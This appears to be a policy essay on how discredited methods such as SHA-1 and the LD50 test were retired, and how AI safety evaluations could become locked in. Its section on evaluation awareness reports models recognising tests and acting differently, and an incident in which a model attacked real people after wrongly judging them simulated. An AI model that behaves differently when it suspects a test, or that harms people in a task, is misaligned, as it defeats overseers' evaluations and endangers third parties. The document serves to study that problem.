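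The formula is correct for a single password, but an attacker who fails can start on the next one. Suppose the attacker can try a tenth of all possible passwords in 90 days. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it within 900 days. If the user picks a new random password every 90 days, the chance that the attacker finds none of the ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker still succeeds about 65% of the time. *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2015) showed that this figure never drops below about 63%, however often the user changes the password.

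Even that modest benefit depends on people choosing unrelated passwords, which they often don't. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied more than 7,700 old accounts at a university. Given a user's earlier password and unlimited guesses, their program could find at least 41% of the later ones within seconds. For 17% of the accounts, five guesses at the login page were enough. The figures come from one university, but they undermine the main remaining argument for forced changes, that a change locks out someone who has stolen the old password.

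In June 2017, NIST reversed its advice on periodic password changes. The new edition of its guideline, SP 800-63B, stated that systems "should not" require them, which in NIST's usage is a recommendation. Two years later, Microsoft dropped password expiry from the security settings it recommends for Windows. The 2025 revision of the NIST guideline, *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, turned the recommendation into a prohibition. Systems "SHALL NOT" require periodic changes, but they must force a change if there is evidence that the password has been compromised.

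Seven years after NIST reversed its advice on password expiry, Hickford (2024) told the agency that many security professionals he had worked with still thought it recommended expiry. This is one person's impression, given in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a comment on the draft revision. Hickford suggested adding the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire", but NIST left it out of the final rule on periodic changes.

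Regular password changes also remained in rulebooks that NIST does not control. PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose on businesses handling card payments, required changes every 90 days without exception until version 4.0 in March 2022. That version still requires them where a password is the only thing a user needs to log in, unless the business continuously analyses the security of its accounts and adjusts access in real time. Businesses could follow the old version until 31 March 2024. A company that uses one login system for card data and for a federal service could therefore be both required and forbidden to force regular password changes. It can avoid the conflict by adding a second login step, such as a code from a phone, which may be what the drafters of PCI DSS wanted.

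### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. Digital signature software signs a file's fingerprint instead of the whole file. If an attacker can make two contracts with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the harmful one.

Trying files at random should take about 2⁸⁰ computations to find a SHA-1 collision, which is two different files with the same hash. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed fewer than 2⁶⁹, or about one two-thousandth as many. That was still too many for anyone to carry out, but the method showed that SHA-1 was weaker than intended.

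NIST already had a replacement, the SHA-2 family, which it had standardised in 2002. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to switch completely after 2010. But in 2011 NIST classed SHA-1 signatures as deprecated, meaning still allowed but risky, and it banned agencies from making new ones only after the end of 2013. Agencies could still use SHA-1 to check old signatures and for other purposes that do not depend on preventing collisions. NIST still drew this distinction in a policy notice from August 2015.

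Browser makers forced public websites to stop using SHA-1. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, and a browser that rejects the certificate shows visitors a warning instead of the page. Industry rules barred the authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates for websites from 1 January 2016, though SecurityWeek dates the end of issuance to a year later. The leading browsers had announced that they would stop accepting such certificates in early 2017, so a site owner who did nothing would have lost visitors.

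In February 2017, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google disclosed the first practical technique for producing a SHA-1 collision (Vumetric, *Goodbye SHA-1*, 2022). They published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The web had largely stopped using SHA-1 by then, so the demonstration mainly put pressure on its other users.

The remaining uses of SHA-1 will last until the end of 2030. After that, according to NIST, any validated cryptographic module (the software or hardware that does the encryption) that includes SHA-1 as an approved algorithm will move to a historical list, and federal agencies will not be allowed to buy it. NIST (2022) gave companies eight years' notice and urged them to submit new versions early because validation requests pile up before deadlines. NIST also has to remove the SHA-1 specification from the standard and revise other publications that refer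 to it. It had not begun drafting the new standard when it decided to make the revision.

### The LD50 test

The LD50 of a substance is the dose that kills half of the animals that receive it, usually expressed in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In 1981 the OECD made the oral version of the test an international standard, Test Guideline 401. A laboratory gave different doses to at least three groups of animals, typically of ten rats each, and estimated the LD50 from the number of deaths at each dose. The OECD's member countries also agreed to accept one another's data from tests that followed its guidelines, so a company could run the test once and use the result in many countries.

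Zbinden and Flury-Roversi (1981) argued in *Significance of the LD50-Test for the Toxicological Evaluation of Chemical Substances* that the LD50 is not a biological constant, because it varies with the animals' strain, age and diet and with laboratory conditions. A test with many animals therefore gives a number that looks more exact than it is. Regulators seldom needed the exact number, since they mostly used it to put a substance into a hazard class. In the current UN system, one class runs from 50 to 300 mg/kg, so two laboratories that reported 80 and 240 would put the substance in the same class.

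The OECD cut the minimum number of animals in 1987 and then adopted three replacements:

| Guideline | Adopted | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 420, fixed dose procedure | 1992 | Looks for clear signs of poisoning at set doses and avoids doses expected to kill |
| 423, acute toxic class method | 1996 | Doses three animals at a time and uses the number of deaths to choose the next step |
| 425, up-and-down procedure | 1998 | Doses one animal at a time, then raises the dose if it survives and lowers it if it dies |

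In 1999, Britain stopped licensing the oral LD50 test where a suitable alternative existed. The OECD revised its three replacements for the test in December 2001 and deleted the original, Guideline 401, a year later. One of the replacements, Guideline 425, still produces an estimate of the LD50, so regulators whose rules required an LD50 figure could also give up the old test.

Older results remained usable, but a laboratory that started a new test under Guideline 401 lost the guarantee that other countries would accept the results. That guarantee, which had protected the old method, now favoured its replacements. But the deletion covered only this guideline. Manufacturers of botulinum toxin, the active ingredient of Botox, kept measuring the strength of each batch by finding the dose that killed half of a group of mice. In 2011 the FDA approved one company's cell-based alternative.

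### What separated quick removal from slow

The table shows the number of years from the critique to each formal change. The "Practice" entries give the best available sign of whether people had stopped using the method.

| Method | Decisive critique | Formal change | Practice | Who could change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-HDBK-217 | Early 1990s | 1995, guidance only (under 5 years); not withdrawn after more than 30 | 80% of respondents still used it in 2008 | Department of Defense |
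| Periodic password changes | 2010 | 2017, advised against (7 years); 2025, prohibited (15) | Microsoft dropped them in 2019; PCI DSS kept them in some cases | NIST for federal systems, others for their own rules |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | End of 2013, new federal signatures banned (9 years); end of 2030, all uses (26) | Gone from most of the web by early 2017 | NIST for federal systems, browser makers for the web |
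| Oral LD50, Guideline 401 | 1981 | 2002, deleted (21 years) | Britain stopped licensing it in 1999 where alternatives existed | OECD member countries |

The lags depend heavily on which critique counts as decisive. If the contrary data of 1961 were decisive, the handbook took 34 years to lose its status as a requirement. The choice of end point matters just as much for SHA-1, which had left most of the web 12 years after the 2005 attack but is due to stay in federal rules for 26 years after it.

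A public demonstration of failure seems to matter less than one might expect. The 1987 radio test showed enormous prediction errors for equipment that soldiers depended on, yet the handbook remained in use for decades afterward, and its supporters could explain away any single bad prediction. SHA-1 certificates were already being phased out before anyone had published a collision. Cryptographers had agreed on what the 2005 result meant, and each improvement in the attack reduced the computation needed for a real collision, so browser makers could act on a forecast.

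There is better evidence that fields remove a failed method when they have an accepted replacement. SHA-2 was already three years old when Wang and her colleagues announced their attack on SHA-1. The OECD took 21 years to delete Guideline 401, but it did so one year after revising the last of the replacements, which suggests that it spent most of the delay developing them and getting countries to agree. In reliability prediction, engineers who quickly need a single number for a bid can still get it from the handbook. The handbook's main rival, physics of failure, models how each part breaks, for example how many times a solder joint can heat and cool before it cracks. The Department of Defense's contract guidance notes that such models do not yet exist for every component and are difficult to use for estimating the reliability of a whole weapon in the field.

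The password rule fits this explanation poorly, because an organisation can stop forcing password changes without replacing them. The number of documents that had copied the rule is a more plausible cause of delay. Rolling Thunder Security, an unsigned website, lists payment, health and privacy rules that cite NIST's guideline or borrow its language. NIST could reverse its advice in one edition, but the owners of those other documents each had to notice the change, accept it and revise their text. Copying also kept the handbook in use longer. Peter and colleagues list ten methods related to it, half of which were still active in 2015, including one for telecommunications equipment.

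Each of the four methods had an owner with the authority to remove it from at least one important rulebook, so the difference lies in how the owners used that authority. The Department of Defense told contractors that they no longer had to follow the handbook, but did not tell its own staff to reject predictions based on it. NIST's first deadline for SHA-1 also passed without a full switch, so an end date alone is not enough. Browsers gave users a reason to meet the deadline by blocking websites that still used SHA-1, and the OECD's member countries did so by withdrawing the guarantee that other countries would accept the test.

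These four cases can only suggest causes. The comparison considers five possible causes (demonstration, replacement, owner, end date and copying) for only four cases, and several of the causes occur together. People also remember these cases because the removals were dramatic or the methods notorious, whereas a committee that quietly drops a bad test leaves little to study. The consequences of error also differed. A forged signature can cause an immediate, traceable loss, while a bad reliability forecast may only show up years later as a larger bill for spare parts.

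A better study would start with every method in one rulebook at a fixed date and follow them all, including those that nobody criticised. The OECD's test guidelines would suit this because they are numbered and dated, and the OECD records deletions. Researchers could note when critics first published serious evidence against each test and when a replacement became available, then check which date better predicts the test's removal.

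## Where AI safety evaluations could be locked in

Lawmakers have so far avoided writing named tests into their published rules for the most capable AI models. The EU's code of practice requires valid evaluations, while the laws of California and New York mainly require developers to publish how they assess risks. A particular test could still become hard to remove once developers build it into the thresholds, tables and software they use to meet these general duties. A model can also recognise a test of its behaviour and act differently during it, a problem that saliency maps do not have.

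### The EU code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

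Companies that sign the code commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The chapter gives examples of methods, such as question sets, benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but does not specify any particular test.

The evaluations must have what the chapter calls "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself, which a company can support by keeping test data out of training. External validity means the result can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Reproducibility means other researchers get consistent results under the same conditions.

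The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what providers accept as best practice. In principle, a discredited test therefore stops meeting the requirement without a committee vote. But the provider is the first to judge whether a test still meets the requirement, and it has to justify its choice of method only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks.

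The drafters did name specific technology in the chapter's cybersecurity measures, including encryption with at least 256-bit security and 802.1X, a protocol that checks devices before they join a network. Companies can use alternatives that achieve the same objective. The drafters therefore seem to have deliberately avoided naming safety tests because that field is less settled.

The chapter also nearly contains a retirement trigger, a condition written in advance that ends or suspends the use of an evaluation. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. One of the listed reasons is that developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted". Signatories must then reconsider their conclusion about the model, but the chapter does not require them to stop using the evaluation.

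Following this voluntary code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter has no procedure for amending its text, though the drafters urged the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the field changes. Under the chapter, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. If a standards committee named a test, companies could then adopt it without any change to the code.

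### State laws and an unpublished federal framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework that "explains how the company identifies, assesses, and mitigates catastrophic risks" (Latham & Watkins). They must also put the framework into practice (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*) and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). The published documents must cover how the company tested its models for dangerous capabilities (United States Studies Centre).

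SB 53 requires developers to have a process and disclose it, but lets them choose the tests. A company could probably comply while using a discredited test, as long as it described the test honestly. But publication at least gives researchers a chance to notice. A developer can replace a test by revising its own framework, whereas changing the law would take another act of the legislature.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law "closely tracks" California's in many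 respects.

A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). If the office wanted more specific requirements, it might name a test in a regulation. That test would be easier to remove than one named in the act, because the office could delete it without going back to the legislature.

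The federal framework is harder to assess because the government has not published it. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day window. Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In early November the administration was still declining to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release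 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A secret test is unlikely to leak into training data, but outside researchers cannot discredit a test they know nothing about. If the framework names a flawed test, the flaw could last until an official or a participating company notices it and is willing to raise it.

### The developers' own frameworks

A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for and what the developer will do if a model becomes too dangerous. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's was already at version 3.0 and Anthropic's at version 2.2, which shows how readily companies revise them. Newer versions may have replaced those since, but Anthropic was still reporting evaluations under its framework in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026)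 outlines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its test results, and lists a separate section for these evaluations.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it calls for | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary | A property: valid, reproducible, state-of-the-art evaluations | No procedure in the chapter; the AI Office can add guidance |
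| California, SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | A process: publish and follow a framework | The legislature; developers revise their own frameworks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A process much like California's | The legislature; a state office can add rules |
| US federal framework | Final since August 2026, but unpublished | Unknown | The federal government |
| Developers' frameworks | In use, with frequent new versions | Risk thresholds and a process; the company chooses the tests | The company |

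### Where a particular test could harden

Risk thresholds are one likely place for an evaluation to be locked in. The EU code requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers based on what a model can do, and a benchmark score is an easy way to make a tier measurable. Suppose a company had set its threshold at 85% on SWE-bench Verified, whose results OpenAI has used under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's audit implies that faulty tests capped the score at about 83.6% for a model that had not seen the solutions, so even an extremely capable model might never have reached the threshold.

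If the threshold for a dangerous model had been 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness would have decided whether GPT-6 Astra counted as dangerous. The model would have crossed the threshold with OpenAI's harness but not with the standard one. A company that discovered such a fault would need a new test and a new threshold, but it would have a reason to keep the old test because critics might suspect it of moving the threshold to let a model through.

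Benchmarks matter even more in the EU code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To use it, a company must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company does not have to use outside evaluators, publish a summary of its report, or update the report every six months.

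A saturated benchmark would make this exemption too easy to get. For example, a company relying on ARC-AGI-1 could have treated the strongest model OpenAI listed in September as roughly equal to the weakest. Contamination could have the same effect, since an older model that had memorised answers would provide an inflated baseline.

The code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, holding them to its evaluation rules and calling for a safety margin. These protections work only if someone keeps checking the benchmarks, and the company that benefits from the exemption checks them first.

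The code also has signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. These evaluations do not have to meet the validity requirements, yet their results help determine whether a model already on sale needs another full assessment. An outdated automated test that missed a new ability could therefore lead a company to skip the better tests that would have found it.

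System cards also encourage repetition. Mowshowitz's outline of the Mythos 5.2 card has a heading for "the usual" training summary and describes the alignment risk section as a "delta", a list of changes from an earlier assessment. He has reviewed so many cards that he concentrates on what is new. Readers who do the same are less likely to ask whether the old evaluations still measure anything. A developer that drops an evaluation loses the comparison with its earlier models and may appear to be hiding a bad result.

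Leading developers had a commercial reason to drop SWE-bench from their headline results, because scores had saturated and no longer set new models apart. They have no such reason to drop many safety tests, because a test that every new model passes still makes each one look safe.

Evaluators may also settle on the same software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers an evaluation toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it began releasing parts of the other software it uses for evaluations. The EU code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Sharing lets many users find bugs and makes results easier to compare, but it also spreads any flaw in a test to everyone who runs it. Under the code, 20 business days counts as enough time for most evaluations, which gives evaluators a strong incentive to adapt an existing suite instead of building and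 validating a new one.

Copied text is less worrying if it explains how to choose tests instead of naming specific ones. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) has published example language for a safety framework that anyone may copy, including a section on "selecting or building suitable evaluations". METR cautions that the document does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. Companies that copy it could still end up with a weak process, but the wording would not tie them to a particular benchmark.

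### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural evaluations use what a model does in a test to predict what it will do in real use. The prediction can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Similarly, a speed camera can measure every passing car accurately and still reveal little about how people drive on the next stretch of road. In the EU code's terms, such a measurement has internal validity but lacks external validity.

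The UK's AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. The figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often it changed its behaviour as a result. But Anthropic says that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

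Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. A judge model scored transcripts from the company's automated audits and found that in 43% of them, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that awareness "shape a substantive choice". The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. These numbers come from the Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post credits Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness and admitting that it affects the company's confidence, but objects that the card barely estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

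A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better or worse than usual. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations in which AISI later recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

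Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to explain an improvement. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about whether better training or evaluation awareness was responsible, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either would lower the rate of bad behaviour in the test, so the rate alone cannot show which was responsible. OpenAI faces the same difficulty, since it says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

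### What a low rate can still support

Suppose that an evaluator runs 500 cases and sees no bad behaviour, and that the model considers the possibility of a test in 480 of them, or 96%. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, all 500 cases count. The usual 95% upper limit on the true rate of bad behaviour, p, is the value at which a clean result in all n cases would have only a 5% chance:

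(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 500, p is about 0.6%. In the worst case, suspicion prevents all bad behaviour, and only the 20 cases in which the model suspected nothing are informative. That makes n = 20 and p about 14%. At the same rate of suspicion, the evaluator would need 12,500 cases to get 500 informative ones.

| What the evaluator assumes | Informative cases | Upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour |
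|---|---|---|
| Suspicion has no effect | 500 | 0.6% |
| Suspicion prevents all bad behaviour | 20 | 14% |

All of these numbers except the 96% are invented, and the second row is deliberately pessimistic. Even that row is only valid if the 20 cases resemble real use and the evaluator can identify them. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so some of the 20 may belong with the other 480.

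A low rate is still evidence that the model can follow its rules across the tested situations, and that any tendency to misbehave is not strong enough to persist when it suspects a test. It is also some evidence of how the model behaves in real situations that it mistakes for tests. AISI's July incident shows that such mistakes happen and that real people can be the targets. If two versions of a model are about equally likely to suspect a test, a rise in bad behaviour from one to the next is a warning worth investigating.

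The low rate does not support the claim that the model would behave just as well when it believes its actions have real consequences. A company that wants to make this claim needs other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in actual use. This evidence may become harder to get. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

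Bad evaluation results are more reliable than good ones when a model may suspect it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Capability tests have a similar asymmetry. A model that produces a working attack on new software has that ability, whatever it suspected about the test. But a model that fails may lack the ability or may not have made a full effort, which is why the EU code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations.

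### How far the comparison with saliency maps holds

Safety evaluations, like saliency maps, can give reassuring results that have little to do with what people want to know. Guided backpropagation can produce a plausible map of a network that has learned nothing, and a model that would misbehave elsewhere can pass a behavioural test. Researchers can check either method by applying it to a model with a known defect. They check saliency maps by scrambling the network's weights, and they can check safety evaluations using what the EU code calls "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait to study it.

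A behavioural test fails its sanity check if it finds nothing wrong with a deliberately flawed model. Catching that model meets only a minimum requirement, as passing a sanity check did for Grad-CAM in 2018. The flawed model may be less likely to suspect that it is being tested than the model the company wants to release.

A closer parallel is the classifier that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP. It hid its bias whenever it detected the artificial inputs these methods use. They had to design it to do this, but today's most capable models could behave differently in tests than in real use without anyone intending it, because they can reason about their situation.

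Evaluation awareness also makes a test's validity less likely to last. A behavioural test can work on one model and fail on its successor, whereas a classifier does not make a saliency method more dependent on an image's edges by learning about heat maps. A validation study of a behavioural test from last year is therefore weak support for this year's result, and a document that cites the study without naming the model it covered would mislead readers even if every number were correct.

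So far, though, safety evaluations are the milder case of lock-in. No published law or code discussed here requires a particular test, and a company can change its suite with the next release. The EU code even explicitly requires evaluations to be valid, whereas many of the governance tools that mention SHAP or LIME give no warning about them. The main reason for concern is the lack of an accepted replacement. Toxicologists deleted the old LD50 guideline only after they had alternatives, and nobody has yet shown how to measure what a highly capable model does when it is certain that no one is testing it. Developers may therefore keep running weakened tests even if no rule requires them to.

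A safety evaluation can also be central to the decision to release a model, whereas a heat map usually accompanies a diagnosis that the manufacturer has tested separately. Under the EU code, signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Outside reviewers can question that judgment, but they may see little more than the company's account, which leaves them in much the same position as an examiner who has only a heat map. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it relied solely on the company's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

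Anthropic's 43% figure also combines the two kinds of method. An automated investigator used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal state, and the judge model scored what they showed. These tools work differently from saliency maps, so the 2018 results do not discredit them. But anyone who uses their readings to decide how much to trust a safety test first has to show that the readings depend on what the model is doing.

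## How to write evaluation rules that retire failed methods

Drafters can keep failed tests out of compliance documents by requiring a result that any sound test could show, without naming a test, or by naming a test and stating in advance what will end its use. Benchmark makers have already tried some parts of these approaches, such as corrected editions and new tasks. Most procedures for removing a test from an official list are still proposals.

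### Requiring a property

A rule could set a test for explanations rather than require a saliency map. The provider would have to show that covering the highlighted region changes the diagnosis more than covering a random region of the same size. Any method could qualify, including one not yet invented, and a map that doesn't depend on the model would probably fail. The EU's code of practice takes this approach when it requires valid evaluations without specifying which ones. This adds little work for the drafters, but examiners then have to judge the evidence instead of checking it against a list.

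The main difficulty is that the provider decides how to measure the property. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that measures of explanation quality depend on many settings, which people can adjust until a method looks good. In the example above, a provider could cover the region with black, grey or a blur, and report whichever changed the diagnosis most. The rule would have to specify which to use or require the provider to report the results for all three.

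### Evidence beside every score

A second design requires providers to file evidence that a test works along with their results on it. Ganhotra proposes this for coding benchmarks under the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any unstated requirements the tests depend on, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. A buyer who saw a score of 80% on all tasks and 66% on the cleaner ones could then ask about the difference.

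For explanations in medical devices, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a scorecard. They work at the FDA, but the scorecard is a research proposal and manufacturers do not have to use it. One part describes the method, its intended users, its known limits and how the developer validated it. The other part assesses four criteria in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: does the explanation stay similar when the input changes slightly?
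2. Plausibility: does it match what an expert would mark?
3. Fidelity: does it reflect how the model works? One suggested check is to randomise the model's weights, as in the 2018 sanity checks.
4. Usefulness: do clinicians work better or faster with it?

The team tried the first three on a model that detects breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms. Half contained a lesion, and the team knew exactly where it was because the images were synthetic. They compared heat maps from Eigen CAM, which shows the dominant pattern in the network's internal activity, and Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records how the prediction changes. The maps varied noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better and scored higher on fidelity. The team did not test usefulness, which requires a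 study with clinicians.

Lago and colleagues leave the scorecard's pass thresholds to each application, so a manufacturer could report Eigen CAM's poor fidelity and still ship the map. The order of the criteria is also questionable, because the proposed sequence puts plausibility before fidelity. Suppose a model identifies sick patients by a label in the corner of the scan, and the heat map correctly highlights the label. The map would fail on plausibility because no radiologist would mark that corner, and it would be tested no further, even though it had exposed a dangerous fault in the model. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

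The measures used in a scorecard can be faulty too. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova) therefore proposes an XAI (explainable AI) Evaluation Card for each new measure of explanation quality. Its four sections cover what the measure is meant to capture, where it applies and what it assumes, how it was validated, and how it relates to other measures. The card has two unusual fields, one for ways a method could score well without being any better and one for known failures.

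Their completed example is Deletion AUC, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and tracks how fast the model's confidence falls. According to the card, a method could score well on this measure by choosing pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural, so confidence drops for the wrong reason. The measure can also mislead when features are correlated, because the model can still use a correlated feature that remains. The covering test suggested above has both weaknesses.

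The example also shows how easily a card can go wrong. It treats a high AUC (area under the confidence curve) as good, but under the usual definition a smaller area is better, because a faithful map makes confidence fall quickly. An engineer who followed the card with standard software could pick the worse of two methods.

Such forms take little time to fill in compared with running the tests behind them. But an organisation can fill in every field and change nothing, as Power's theory of auditing predicts. The forms make a failed method easier to notice, but someone still has to remove it.

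### Expiry dates

With an expiry date, a test drops out unless someone shows that it still works. NIST's 2030 end date for SHA-1 is an example. The benefit depends on how often the date comes round. Suppose that half of all tests fail within m months, at a constant risk, and that every T months reviewers replace any test that has failed. The share of the time during which a failed test is in use is

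1 − (1 − 2^(−T/m)) / (T × ln 2 / m)

If m is 18, as in the earlier estimate based on SWE-bench Verified, a five-year review cycle leaves a failed test in place 61% of the time. A yearly cycle cuts that to 20%. A six-month cycle cuts it to 11%, but requires twice as many reviews as a yearly one.

These figures assume that reviewers catch every failure. In practice they may renew a test because everyone uses it, so renewal should depend on new evidence and not on a vote alone. Age is also only a rough guide to when a test should be retired. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports high saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks studied. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old but already 42.9% among those released in the previous two years, so a five-year expiry date would have come too late for many of the newer ones.

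### Retirement triggers

A retirement trigger applies whenever evidence against a method appears. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, too many wrong answers in the answer key, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and changes in what the labels mean. The paper deliberately sets no thresholds and compares its criteria to case law, which develops with each decision. This flexibility suits researchers, but a company that wants to keep a test could argue for years about how much contamination is too much.

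Numbers reduce the scope for argument, provided the rule also fixes how to calculate them. Akhtar and colleagues offer an index of saturation that compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

U = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α ]
S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / U)²)

Here n is the number of tasks, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to test size. S is close to 1 when the leading models are indistinguishable, and in the study, 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

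The saturation category of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro depends heavily on α. In Dan and colleagues' results, the best system solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks and the fifth-best 95.6%. With the default α of 0.5, S is 0.47, or moderate saturation. With α = 0 it is 0.97, or very high, and with α = 1 it is practically zero. The choice of α could therefore determine whether the test is retired. Akhtar and colleagues found that changing α barely altered the ranking of their 60 benchmarks, but only about a fifth of them stayed in the same category. The index is good for deciding which benchmarks to examine first. As a legal trigger, it would need a fixed α and a requirement that scores be near the ceiling, since weak models can also score similarly on a test that is too hard for all of them.

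A trigger should apply to each part of a test that people report separately. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, that found errors in 6.49% of all questions but in 57% of those it analysed on virology. A 10% error threshold for the whole set would have kept the virology questions, which would matter most to a regulator worried about biological weapons.

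### Lists with a named owner

A standard could refer to a list of accepted tests maintained by someone else, so that a test can be removed without revising the standard. San Joaquin and colleagues instead suggest a list of retired tests, and sketch how the EU's AI Office could run one for dangerous capabilities. The office would review common benchmarks and publish a report on each one it retired, giving its reasons, naming alternatives and explaining how to read old results. It would also notify national authorities and developers, and companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their published documentation by a set date. Benchmark makers could appeal.

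Kaye and Dixon recommend that publishers of existing guidance or catalogues document each tool and the context it suits, have it reviewed and audited, look for conflicts of interest, and check that it does what the policy needs. They also suggest adapting an OECD framework so that catalogue owners act as gatekeepers. For routine work they recommend the Plan-Do-Study-Act cycle from quality management, in which an organisation plans a change, tries it, studies the result and acts on it. The cycle would be stronger with a set trigger for action, because otherwise each publisher decides how bad a result has to be before it acts.

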